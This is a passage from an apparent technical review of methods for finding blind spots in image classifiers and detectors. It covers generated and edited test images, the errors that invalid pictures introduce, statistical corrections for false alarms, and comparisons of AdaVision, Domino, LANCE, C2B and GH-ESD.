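If the 84% figure is precision, the detector helps somewhat, though about one in six accepted pictures still lacks the object. If it is recall, the detector rejected 99 good pictures along with only about one bad one, leaving a set with a slightly higher share of bad pictures than the original. Dividing 521 by 620 (521 plus 99) also gives 84%, but that would be recall only if all 521 pictures the detector judged correctly contained the object. In either case, at least 13% of the accepted pictures lacked the object, because the detector accepted no more than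 600 pictures and 79 of them were bad.

The people's answers can also be wrong, because ImageNet has many dog breeds that most people can't tell apart and only one person judged each picture. The study asked only about the label, so a picture of a bicycle would pass even if the frozen lake in its caption were missing. If SDXL ever leaves out the added element, the share of pictures that fully match their captions is lower. Newer generators may well do better, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

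### Editing one thing in a real photograph

Two photographs of bicycles, one by day and one by night, will usually differ in much besides the light. If the target model recognises only one of them, the reason might be the angle, the distance or the colour of the frame. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, deal with this by changing one thing in a real photograph and leaving the rest alone. Their method works like this:

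1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example as "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall".
2. A language model changes one element of the caption, such as "brick wall" to "hedge". It can alter the main subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (turning a photo into a sculpture or a painting).
3. A text filter removes edits that are too close in meaning to the label, since these might change the right answer.
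4. The image generator Stable Diffusion runs backwards from the photograph to noise. The program then adjusts the generator's settings until a forward run reproduces the photograph almost exactly.
5. The generator runs forwards again with the edited caption. For part of the run it reuses the original run's attention maps, which record how words and areas of the picture relate. This keeps the layout in place while the wall becomes a hedge.

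Changing a background requires departing further from the original picture than changing a colour does, so LANCE tries several settings for how long to reuse the original maps. It judges the results with CLIP embeddings. The change from the old picture to the new one should point in roughly the same direction as the change between their captions, and the new picture should match the new caption better than it matches the old one.

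For the second step, Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 600 example edits, then trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, to write similar ones. The whole method starts from a photograph, so it suits testers who already have labelled pictures. A tester with a list of topics could write the edits directly.

In one example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies, but not after LANCE changed the huskies into schnauzers. Few photographs show schnauzers pulling a sled, and any that exist would differ from the husky picture in other ways too. Comparing the original with the edited image gives much more direct evidence that the dogs' breed caused the failure.

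Some pairs differ in more than the intended change. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered the people's apparent race. In both cases, a tester who blamed a failure on the job in the caption could be wrong. Background edits sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture, and raters gave these edits the lowest average score for success, 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for all edits.

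Editing is also slow. Sivakumar and colleagues measured about 19 minutes of computing per image for one round of LANCE, compared with under two minutes for three rounds of drawing new pictures with Goldilocks. Since the edit has to keep most of the original photograph, it can't easily change a side view of a bicycle into a view from above.

### What invalid images do to the failure rate

Pictures that lack the labelled object push the failure rate up, and a simple formula shows by how much. If v is the share of valid pictures, f the true failure rate on them, and g the share of invalid pictures on which the tester marks the model wrong, then:

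measured failure rate = v × f + (1 − v) × g

Suppose that 84% of the pictures are valid, the detector actually fails on 20% of those, and the tester marks it wrong on 90% of the invalid ones. The measured failure rate is 0.84 × 0.20 + 0.16 × 0.90 = 0.312, or about 31%. About 46% of those measured failures would come from pictures with no bicycle in them.

Comparing the topic with a baseline from the same source removes some of this error, but only if both contain the same share of bad pictures. That is unlikely, because plain bicycles are easier to find and draw than bicycles on frozen lakes. The inflation tends to be worst for the strangest topics, which testers are also most inclined to believe are blind spots.

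Pictures that show the object but not the condition pull the measured failure rate towards the baseline, because they behave like ordinary pictures. In C2B's Bing results for objects, 43% of the pictures matched both label and attribute, 46% matched only the label, and 11% lacked the label. Suppose a classifier fails on 50% of bicycles at night and 10% of ordinary bicycles, and is marked wrong on 90% of pictures without a bicycle. With C2B's proportions, its measured failure rate for night would be 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.90, or 36%. If night made no difference, the measured rate would be 19%, so a real gap of 40 points would be measured as 17.

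For look-alike topics, the opposite error can occur. If the topic is "pair of round spectacles" and an image happens to include a bicycle in the background, a detector that correctly reports the bicycle appears to have raised a false alarm.

A few bad pictures could account for much of the fall in accuracy that LANCE reports. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited pictures, and the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. Prabhu and colleagues reasonably call this high, but the falls in accuracy they measured were also small, at 5.8 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 4.2 for ConvNeXt, a newer classifier. ResNet-50 was right on 79.9% of the original photographs. If 5% of the edited pictures no longer fit their label, ResNet-50 got all of those wrong, and the edits had no other effect, its accuracy would fall to 75.9%, which would account for 4.0 of the 5.8 points. The same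 calculation for ConvNeXt accounts for the whole fall. This is a worst case based on only 50 pictures, but it makes LANCE's average falls weaker evidence than they look. An individual pair, such as the huskies and schnauzers, is easier to trust because anyone can look at it.

Searching for difficult pictures makes the problem of missing objects worse. In each round, Goldilocks keeps the caption whose picture gave a classifier the most trouble and builds the next captions on it. A picture without the object is very likely to give a classifier trouble, so its caption is likely to be kept. In the first round on ImageNet, there were about five accepted pictures per source photograph. If 13% of accepted pictures lack the object and the errors are independent, about half of the source photographs have at least one such picture. AdaVision would have the same problem if it searched for more pictures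 like the failures before a person had removed the off-topic ones.

### Checks that help

The most direct check is to have a person look at the pictures. In Gao and colleagues' study of AdaVision, testers first decided whether a picture was on-topic, then whether the target model had passed. They could also reject pictures that would never occur in the intended use. AdaVision trains a second classifier on these decisions to move pictures that are probably off-topic to the end of the list. Training takes less than a second, so AdaVision repeats it after every round.

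Looking at 50 pictures per topic is reasonable for one label, but not for the 54,008 pictures Goldilocks produced in its first round on ImageNet. A quicker option is to look only at the apparent failures. In the example above, 100 pictures would give about 31 failures, of which about 14 would have no bicycle. Removing those leaves 17 failures in 86 pictures, which is the true rate of 20%. This works because the model was marked wrong on nearly all the invalid pictures. Checking only the failures would miss pictures that show an ordinary bicycle instead of one at night, so the tester should also look at some of the passes.

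Object detectors check pictures faster than people do, but the Goldilocks figures suggest that they let through many bad ones. They may also remove good ones. If the detector can't find a bicycle under snow, for example, it will remove the pictures on which the target model is most likely to fail.

Checking captions takes little effort and prevents some bad images. Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 edited captions by hand and found that their filter had caught about 98% of the edits that changed the label. One edit it missed, for the label "space bar", replaced a typewriter with a painting, which wouldn't usually have a space bar. Goldilocks's perplexity filter applies a looser test, removing captions that read oddly. Neither filter can detect whether the generator draws what the caption describes.

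Starting from pictures with known labels prevents the worst kind of error, a picture of the wrong object. Guimard and colleagues limited C2B's search to ImageNet photographs already labelled with the right object, so only the attribute could be wrong. They then compared C2B's findings with those based on LLaVA's attribute labels for the whole test set, on a scale from −1 (complete contradiction) to 1 (full agreement). Agreement rose from 0.27–0.29 to 0.40–0.48, depending on the classifier. However, C2B found fewer of the weaknesses that people had annotated, and this approach only works for conditions that appear in a labelled collection.

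Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether target models fail on generated pictures simply because the pictures are artificial. They had SDXL draw pictures with no unusual additions ("a photo of a bicycle"). Classifiers were at most about one percentage point less accurate on these than on real photographs, and some were more accurate. Prabhu and colleagues ran a similar test, using their editing method to reproduce each photograph without changing anything. ResNet-50's accuracy was 79.9% both before and after, and none of the four classifiers lost more than 0.4 points.

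These controls are good evidence that an artificial look alone doesn't cause the failures. They are weaker evidence that the generator can draw the unusual topics, since a plain bicycle is about the easiest thing to draw. Sivakumar and colleagues' comparison of generators suggests that drawing ability matters. Average accuracy on first-round pictures was 77% with SDXL, 69% with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 61% with PixArt-Σ. The target models were the same, so the 16-point difference presumably comes from how the generators drew the pictures. A harder control would use equally complicated captions that describe ordinary scenes, such as "a photo of a bicycle next to a parked car", and put those pictures through the same checks.

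Findings are also worth repeating with pictures from another source. Wiles and colleagues did this after finding that ResNet-50 mistook flies on flowers for bees in Imagen's pictures. They had DALL-E 2 draw 30 plain flies and 30 flies on flowers, and ResNet-50 mistook none of the plain flies for bees but nine of the flies on flowers. With 30 real photographs of each from Google's image search, it mistook none of the plain flies and two of the flies on flowers. ResNet-50 also sometimes took crayfish in nets for a chain-link fence. It did so for none of the plain crayfish and four of the crayfish in nets, both in DALL-E 2's pictures and in real photographs. The counts from real photographs are too small to give a reliable failure rate, but they show that the mistakes also happen outside generated pictures.

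## How can a tester tell a real blind spot from chance?

A language model can propose hundreds of topics in a few minutes, and the target model will do badly on some of them by chance. These false alarms can look as convincing as real blind spots, and their number grows as the tester tries more topics.

### False alarms across many topics

Suppose a tester has 200 topics and none of them is a blind spot. The target model fails on 10% of the images for every topic, which is also its baseline failure rate. The tester looks at 10 images per topic and raises an alarm if at least 4 of them fail. The chance that a harmless topic raises an alarm is:

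P(at least 4 failures) = 1 − Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.013, summing over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 10 images fail. With a 1.3% chance of a false alarm on each topic, a tester who tries 200 topics should expect two or three false alarms and has a 92% chance of at least one. Each of those topics will appear to have a failure rate of 40% or more.

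The simplest remedy is to retest those topics on fresh images. Suppose the tester collects 50 for each topic and keeps the topic only if at least 10 fail. That threshold is a failure rate ten percentage points above the baseline, the same gap that Eyuboglu and colleagues required for Domino. A harmless topic would be kept about 2.5% of the time, so only about one list in sixteen would still contain a false alarm.

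The new count has to exclude the first ten images, since the tester is retesting the topic only because those images went badly. A harmless topic with 4 failures in its first 10 images will have about 5 in the next 50, or 10%. Combining the two sets gives about 9 failures in 60, or 15%, which is still misleadingly high.

Testing in two stages also takes about 2,130 images, compared with 10,000 for looking at 50 images for every topic. However, many real blind spots won't reach the first-stage alarm level of 4 failures out of 10. The next table shows what happens with lower alarm levels, including the chance of flagging a blind spot with a true failure rate of 30%.

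| Failures in 10 that raise an alarm | False alarms expected in 200 harmless topics | False alarms left after the retest | Chance that the blind spot raises an alarm | Chance that it also passes the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.06 | 35% | 34% |
| 3 | 14 | 0.3 | 62% | 59% |
| 2 | 53 | 1.3 | 85% | 82% |

Setting the alarm at 3 failures looks like a good compromise here. The tester has to retest about 14 harmless topics, which takes 700 images, but finds far more of the real blind spots.

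### When fresh images are scarce

If there aren't enough fresh images, the tester can require stronger evidence from the original ones. The usual aim is to limit the *false discovery rate*, which *The Generic Holdout* (2018) defines as the fraction of false hypotheses among those that passed validation.

A standard way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The tester first works out a p-value for each topic, which is the chance of seeing at least that many failures if the topic were harmless. The tester then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

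k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / number of topics) × tolerated false discovery rate

The tester keeps the k topics with the smallest p-values. With 200 topics and a tolerated rate of 10%, the tester keeps a topic with 4 failures in 10 (a p-value of 0.013) only if at least 26 topics did that badly or worse. Chance alone would produce two or three such topics, so if there are 26, most of them are probably real blind spots.

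The procedure needs all the p-values at once, but AdaVision's users explore one topic at a time. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes an alternative called alpha-investing. Its tool, Slice Finder, starts with a budget for false positives, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever it finds a significant group. This keeps the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected total discoveries below a chosen level. Slice Finder uses its budget aggressively on the earliest tests, which works best when the most promising topics come first.

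### Images found by searching for failures

All of these calculations assume that nobody chose the images because the target model fails on them. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A slice discovery method that returned only the other 10% would make the classifier seem to fail on all such pictures.

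AdaVision's search favours failures too. In their user study, Gao and colleagues counted a topic as a bug once a tester had found 8 failures in it for object detection, or 10 for the other tasks, no matter how many successes the tester had seen. But a harmless topic with a 10% failure rate will produce 10 failures in about 100 images, even without a search that favours them. Reaching the count is a good reason to look more closely at a topic, but it doesn't establish that the failure rate is high.

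For their comparison with Domino, Gao and colleagues measured each topic again on 50 images that their testers hadn't seen. They had picked the five topics per label with the most failures, so reusing the same images would have counted those failures a second time. On the new images, a large classifier called ViT-H/14 failed 28.47% of the time on average across 30 AdaVision topics, compared with 1.33% on plain topics such as "a photo of a banana". The AdaVision topics produced about 427 failures in 1,500 images, while the plain rate would have produced about 20, so chance can't explain the overall difference.

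A tester can also use a new search to check whether the topic's wording fits the failures. If the tester has been looking at half-buried bicycles under the name "bicycle in winter", the new search will also return clean bicycles on snowy streets, and the failure rate will drop. The tester can then rename the topic and test it again.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people's conclusions pass this kind of check. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images, many of which an object recognition model had got wrong. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected up to 40 images matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy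 on the label. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 70 (51%) were correct.

A description that matched more of the images in its group was no more likely to be correct. Among the groups produced by slice discovery methods, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the failures within a larger category on which the model does fine overall. These students were working from observed errors, so we can't infer from the 51% how many knowledge-driven topics would be confirmed by a retest. But it is a good reason to retest a persuasive set of failures before trusting it.

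A search for fresh images can bring in just as many off-topic ones as the old search did. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) derives a correction for this sort of mislabelling. The simple version of the correction assumes that the target model fails equally often on correctly and incorrectly labelled images of the same kind, but the paper's experiments show that this isn't always true.

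### C2B's score and its small samples

C2B, the system from *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, has to judge a very large number of topics, and it does so by comparing the accuracy for each value of an attribute with the average for the other values. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of rectangular birdhouses, 75% of spherical ones and 60% of cylindrical ones. The cylindrical ones then score 0.60 − (0.90 + 0.75) / 2 = −0.225, which would make them look like a blind spot. (When Guimard and colleagues ran C2B on a real classifier, the spherical ones did worst.)

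However, C2B collects only 20 images for each value, and Guimard and colleagues count any score of at least 0.05 in either direction as a bias. One image in 20 is 0.05, so a chance result on one image can be enough. Suppose shape makes no difference and the classifier recognises 75% of every kind of birdhouse. With 20 images of each shape, about three quarters of the scores would still count as biases.

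Even −0.225 isn't very strong evidence. In the same example, a score that low or lower would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Llama proposes nearly 29 values per label on average, so a tester can expect roughly one such score per label even if the classifier has no blind spots. Distinguishing a true five-point difference from chance would take about 600 images per value instead of 20.

C2B's results on ImageNet photographs look as if chance played a large part. Using pictures from Conceptual 12M, C2B detected 11.2% of ResNet-50's known weaknesses in the right direction. It detected another 11.3% in the wrong direction, reporting that the classifier did better where it really did worse, or the reverse. Tossing a coin would produce about the same split. C2B did better on faces using pictures from Bing, getting the direction right for 12.3% of the known weaknesses and wrong for 6.9%.

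Guimard and colleagues blame the wrong directions on badly matched pictures and the wide range of proposals, but the small samples probably contribute too. The list of known weaknesses may also contain chance findings, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per label and some conditions will appear in just a few of them. C2B's scores are best used to choose which topics to retest.

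### GH-ESD's trend test

In GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues measure how well each image fits a topic, rather than sorting images into those that fit and those that don't. They keep the topic only if errors become more common as the fit improves.

The measurement applies to a region of an image, such as the box around one bicycle. An open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the coordinates of the region and a description such as "bicycle obscured by a person", and has to answer yes or no. Before it answers, it computes a number called a logit for each possible word, and a higher logit makes that word more likely. GH-ESD turns the two logits into a score between 0 and 1:

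score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the logit for "yes" is 2 and the logit for "no" is 0, the score is 0.88. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a number and letting it answer "not sure". Both worked much worse on a subset of their benchmark: their average precision was 0.23 and 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the yes-or-no score.

The next step is to look for a trend:

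1. GH-ESD takes all the regions that score above some cut-off. These form a window.
2. It fits a straight line through them, with the score on the horizontal axis and the error rate on the vertical axis.
3. It moves the cut-off and fits another line, so the windows overlap.
4. It records the largest positive slope from any window and keeps the topic if that slope exceeds a threshold.

For example, with a lowest cut-off of 0.5 and a slope threshold of 0.2, a topic would pass if the fitted error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points between a score of 0.5 and a score of 1. In Zhang and colleagues' example, "Bicycle obscured by a person" passed the test. "Bicycle at night" failed because the detector made fewer errors on the regions that fitted the topic better, even though night sounds like an obvious difficulty for a detector.

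Scoring regions makes the trend clearer than scoring whole images. For "faces partially hidden by objects", the slope was 1.32 when the model judged each face separately, meaning that the error rate rose about 13 percentage points for every 0.1 of score. The slope was 0.84 for whole images, where the detector's success on other faces hid some of its failures.

#### Does taking the largest slope favour chance findings?

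GH-ESD probably mistakes some chance patterns for blind spots, because the slope in a narrow window can vary a lot by luck and GH-ESD keeps the largest positive one. Suppose a topic has 250 regions with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the detector fails on 20% of them regardless of score. A line fitted to all 250 regions would have a slope above 0.2 only about 1% of the time. A line fitted to the 50 regions that score above 0.8 would exceed 0.2 about 42% of the time, because it covers fewer regions and a much smaller range of scores. Picking the largest slope from several windows makes a false alarm even more likely.

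Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that uses Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently errors increase as the score rises. A tester who calculates it once over all of a topic's regions has no choice of window to exploit. The correlation also yields a p-value, which the tester can correct for the number of topics.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions by F1, which combines the share of kept topics that are real with the share of real topics that are kept. The rank correlation scored 0.78 and the largest slope scored 0.77. They report that the results were stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but they give no F1 for the corrected version. The rank correlation seems the better choice, since it does at least as well and is easier to correct.

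However, the benchmark is a weak test of how well either version distinguishes blind spots from chance. In building it, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with the correct answers for everything outside the groups of failures that their experts had defined. This removed most of the scattered errors that cause false alarms in practice. A fairer test would leave those errors in, or shuffle the errors at random among the regions and count how many topics still pass.

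### Does the named feature cause the failures?

Even if a topic's failure rate stays high in every retest, its name can still be misleading about the cause. Retests can show that a detector often misses bicycles in winter, but showing that winter causes the misses requires different evidence.

Suppose the detector misses 10% of bicycles in general but 28% of those in winter pictures. Perhaps 40% of the winter pictures show a bicycle half buried in snow, and the detector misses 55% of those but only 10% of the rest. The miss rate for winter pictures is then 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.28, so the half-buried bicycles account for the whole difference. Plumb and colleagues warn that a smaller group inside a blind spot may be responsible for its failures.

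A description can also leave out the cause of the errors. Domino described one group of ViT-H/14's errors as "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but when Gao and colleagues collected more pictures that matched this description, the classifier failed on only 10% of them. People also struggle to describe these groups. In Johnson and colleagues' study, three students described each group of images, and all three descriptions had the same meaning for only 25% of the groups produced by slice discovery methods.

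The failure rate is enough for some decisions. A company that knows its detector misses many bicycles in winter can delay its release in snowy places without knowing why it misses them. But fixing the detector depends on the cause. If it misses bicycles because snow covers their wheels, training it on thousands of pictures of clean bicycles on snowy streets won't help much.

Retesting on new photographs supports only the claim about the failure rate, because the new photographs will have the same mixture of features as the old ones. GH-ESD's trend test is a little more informative but has the same weakness. If bicycles that fit "obscured by a person" better also tend to be smaller in the picture, errors will rise with the score even if only size matters. A tester can check for this by comparing bicycles of similar size, but this kind of check works only for features someone has thought of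 and measured.

The best evidence about causes comes from changing one feature and leaving everything else alone, as LANCE does when it edits a photograph. Suppose a tester takes 50 photographs of bicycles and adds snow over the wheels in each. The detector goes from right to wrong on 12 of them and from wrong to right on 2. If the snow made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and 12 or more of the 14 changes would be new failures less than 1% of the time. The 36 photographs whose results stayed the same don't affect this calculation.

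Even then, the editing process itself might be confusing the detector. Prabhu and colleagues checked for this by reproducing photographs without changing them, which barely affected accuracy. A stricter check is to make an equally large edit that shouldn't matter, such as adding snow to the ground beside the bicycle. If the detector fails only when the snow covers the wheels, the covered wheels are very likely the cause. The tester also has to look at the edited pictures, because a generator can change more than the caption specifies, as when one turned a woman into a muscular lifeguard.

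Comparing two separately generated sets of pictures, with captions that differ by one phrase, gives weaker evidence than editing the same picture. Wiles and colleagues' flies on flowers, for example, may also differ from their plain flies in size, angle and background. But this method is much easier to apply to a long list of topics. A tester can sensibly use it or a search first to find topics with high failure rates, then retest those topics on fresh images, and edit images only for the few topics that need a fix.

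## Do generated topics find failures that people and error clustering miss?

Generated topics can lead testers to failures that error clustering misses, especially in strong target models that make few mistakes on existing datasets. It is harder to say whether they reveal failures that people would miss, because the main study gave people a language model and a better image search at the same time.

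### AdaVision's user study

For this study, Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people from universities and companies. All had taken at least one graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Each person tested one of three systems during an hour-long video call.

| Task | People | Target model | Subjects | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 16 | ViT-H/14 | bananas, brooms | naming something that isn't in the picture |
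| Object detection | 16 | Google Cloud Vision | bicycles, stop signs | missing every bicycle or stop sign in the picture |
| Captioning | 8 | OFA-Huge, from Alibaba | kitchens, primary schools | a caption that would badly mislead a visually impaired person |

Failures were not easy to find. ViT-H/14 was 90% accurate on both bananas and brooms, and the captioning testers had to ignore mistakes about number, colour, age and gender.

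After ten minutes of practice on another subject, such as wine bottles, each person did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes. They aimed to find as many blind spots as possible, moving on from a topic after 8 failures (for detection) or 10 (for the other tasks). In one round they had the full tool. In the other they could type in any topic, search LAION-5B for it and see the target model's answers, but they had to think of every topic themselves. Gao and colleagues changed the subject between rounds and randomised the order so that people couldn't repeat what had worked before.

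People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. The standardised effect sizes, which compare the average gain with how much it varied from person to person, were 0.59 for classification, 0.88 for detection and 0.97 for captioning. All three gains were statistically significant. The full tool also helped more people reach the number of failures that the study counted as a blind spot:

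| | Full tool | Comparison round |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one blind spot | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 4.10 |

In the exit survey, 84.6% of respondents said they could not have found these failures with their existing error analysis tools. Even so, 12 of the 40 participants found no blind spot with the full tool.

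#### How much was due to the language model?

We can't answer this question from the study, because the comparison round removed three features at once: GPT-3's topic suggestions, the classifier that sorted likely failures to the top, and the search for more pictures like the failures already found. Gao and colleagues' separate experiment showed that the improved search finds more failures even on fixed topics, so it probably accounts for a good part of the doubling.

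The number of people who found a blind spot has the same problem. The number who found two or more rose from 1 to 12, which could have come from topic suggestions or from faster searching. A better search gets a tester to 8 or 10 failures sooner, which leaves more time for the next topic.

The only direct evidence about the suggestions is that 24 of the 34 people who used them called them helpful. The survey had two favourable answers, one for suggestions that led to failures and one for suggestions that gave people ideas, and the published figure doesn't show how many people chose each. A third round with only the suggestions switched off would have shown whether they helped people find failures.

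### How Domino turns errors into topics

Domino, the slice discovery method from Eyuboglu and colleagues, needs no suggestions because it starts from mistakes the target model has already made. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP turns every picture in a labelled dataset into an embedding. For medical data, Domino uses similar models trained on scans and reports.
2. A statistical model sorts the pictures into groups that look alike and on which the target model gives similar answers.
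3. Domino averages the embeddings in each group and subtracts the average for the label, so that it doesn't describe a group of banana pictures simply as "banana". It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.

The second step uses a mixture model, which assumes that each picture belongs to one of several hidden groups. It looks for the groups that make this sum as large as possible:

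Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(embeddingᵢ | j) × P(labelᵢ | j)^γ × P(answerᵢ | j)^γ

Here i runs over the pictures, j runs over the groups, and "answer" is the target model's output. γ sets how much the labels and answers count compared with appearance. With γ at 0, Domino would group pictures by appearance alone, while a high γ makes it group pictures with the same mistake even if they don't look much alike.

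Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known weaknesses, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created some weaknesses by making one kind of example rare in the training data, and others by adding wrong labels or a misleading correlation. Domino identified 36% of the weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

### AdaVision against Domino

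Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on six ImageNet labels: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. Each method supplied 30 topics, five per label. AdaVision's topics came from 20-minute sessions with one person per label, and one of the researchers did the sessions for candles and wine bottles.

They described Domino's groups in two ways. In the original version, the language model BERT fills in the blanks in phrases such as "a photo of banana and ___". In their variant, the model OFA captions every picture in the group, and the caption closest to the group's average becomes the topic.

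Many of the descriptions were useless. BERT produced "a photo of setup by banana", and OFA described one group of lemon errors as three oranges and an apple. Gao and colleagues discarded 61.6% of the BERT descriptions and 33.3% of the OFA ones because they made no sense or didn't mention the label. They also dropped three because they couldn't find pictures for them, including one about munitions and a broom. The table shows the average failure rates for the remaining topics.

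| Source of topics | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain topics, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines, one of which is the 11.5% failure rate of ViT-H/14 on ImageNet's own photographs. But ImageNet accepts only one answer per picture, so that figure counts as failures some answers that Gao and colleagues would have accepted. Plain topics are a better baseline because they use the same image collection and rules as Domino's topics. ViT-H/14 failed five to six times as often on Domino's topics as on plain ones, so Domino had some success, though on average its topics fell short of the ten-point gap that its own developers require.

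#### Was the comparison fair?

Dropping the incoherent descriptions helped Domino, since its users would have to deal with them in practice. But the comparison favored AdaVision in other ways. A person spent 20 minutes on each label, trying topics, looking at the results and rewording the descriptions, and Gao and colleagues then took the five topics with the most failures. Nobody revised Domino's topics. The experiment therefore compares a person using AdaVision with a fully automatic method, and doesn't show whether GPT-3's suggestions are better than clusters of errors.

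Domino also had very few errors to work with. With 50 photographs per label, ViT-H/14's failure rate of 11.5% means about six errors, from which Domino had to form five groups. With the usual γ of 10, the groups contained no errors, so Gao and colleagues raised γ to 40. Higher values made the groups too incoherent.

The ResNet-50 results are more impressive than those for ViT-H/14 because Domino analysed ResNet-50's own errors, while AdaVision reused its topics from the ViT-H/14 sessions unchanged. AdaVision's topics still had more than twice the failure rate of Domino's. They also exposed failures on pictures from another source, with ViT-H/14 wrong on 23.3% of matching pictures from a Google image search.

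Many of AdaVision's topics would be hard to find in a dataset of ordinary photographs. They include a wine bottle in a suitcase, a candle by a window in a snowstorm and a witch flying on a broom. About a quarter of the 30 topics involve toys, ornaments, clip art or silhouettes. A team that only cares about real sandals may not mind if its classifier misses a sandal-shaped Christmas ornament, so some of the 28.5% may not matter in practice.

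Error clustering and generated topics found some of the same failures. One of Domino's descriptions for ResNet-50 was a lemon with a smiley face drawn on it, and Gao and colleagues list the same topic among the weaknesses of ViT-H/14.

### People describe clusters better than Domino does

Domino's poor results could come from its groups or from the descriptions it gives them. The students in Johnson and colleagues' study wrote their own descriptions, so the study provides some evidence on this. The overall figure of 51% correct combines groups from Domino, groups from PlaneSpot (another slice discovery method), and random selections of the target model's mistakes.

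| Pictures shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Groups from Domino | 73% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Requiring a 20-point gap in accuracy is a demanding standard, so 73% is a good result. It suggests that Domino's groups can be much more useful than its captions. All three students who saw one of PlaneSpot's groups of broccoli pictures correctly noticed that the broccoli was on pizza.

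The students also had an easier target model, the small classifier ResNet-18, and Johnson and colleagues kept 75% of a large photo collection for testing. The clustering methods therefore had far more errors to work with than Domino had on ImageNet. Clustering seems to work reasonably well when the target model makes many mistakes and a person interprets the groups. A strong target model tested on a small dataset may make too few mistakes to cluster, and generated topics can help most in that case.

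People who looked at 20 random mistakes named a real blind spot 35% of the time.

### Using a language model to interpret errors

A language model can also replace the person who describes the errors. *LADDER* compares the average embedding of the pictures a classifier gets right with that of the pictures it gets wrong. It then retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences, from captions or medical reports, that best match this difference. From these sentences, GPT-4o proposes features that the classifier may depend on. For each feature, the method checks whether accuracy falls on pictures that lack it.

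On chest X-rays, LADDER found that the classifier relied on chest drains, the example Eyuboglu and colleagues had used. The classifier was right for about 98% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 31% of those without. Because this problem was already known, the result shows only that LADDER can recover a known weakness. In its own experiments, LADDER did better than Domino on all six datasets, with the largest gains on medical images.

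Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, use a simpler approach. They have a model write captions for misclassified pictures and extract the most common keywords. Each keyword then gets a score:

score = average similarity to the misclassified pictures − average similarity to the correctly classified ones

CLIP measures the similarities. A word such as "bird" scores close to zero for a bird classifier because it fits both sets equally well.

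For ants that an ImageNet classifier mistook for bees, one of the keywords was "flower". Wiles and colleagues had found the same association with flies on flowers. For wardrobes in photographs of homes around the world, a keyword was "cave", because many of the wardrobes in low-income homes stood in dark rooms that the captioning model misidentified as caves. A language model asked for unusual places to see a wardrobe might well suggest a cave, but a tester who searched for wardrobes in caves would miss the real problem.

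### Can general knowledge replace the errors?

The LADDER paper argues that an earlier tool, HiBug, produces superficial keywords because it asks a language model about possible weaknesses without showing it any text from the data. Several experiments allow a rough check of that claim.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, had Llama 2 write about a task and took candidate attributes from its text. They trained a small network to convert CLIP's embeddings into the target model's internal features. Because CLIP handles both pictures and text, they could convert sentences instead of pictures, feed the results to the target model's final layer, and see which attributes led to wrong answers. The method needs no labelled pictures.

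They tested it on NICO++ and two other datasets with known biases. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. In CelebA, most of the blond people are women. The score is the fraction of the ten best-matching pictures that come from the group the target model does badly on. For comparison, the table includes figures from Zhang and colleagues, who ran GH-ESD on the same datasets.

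| Method | Starting point | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | errors | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| LADDER | errors and captions | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Jiang and colleagues | general knowledge | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| GH-ESD | general knowledge and images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

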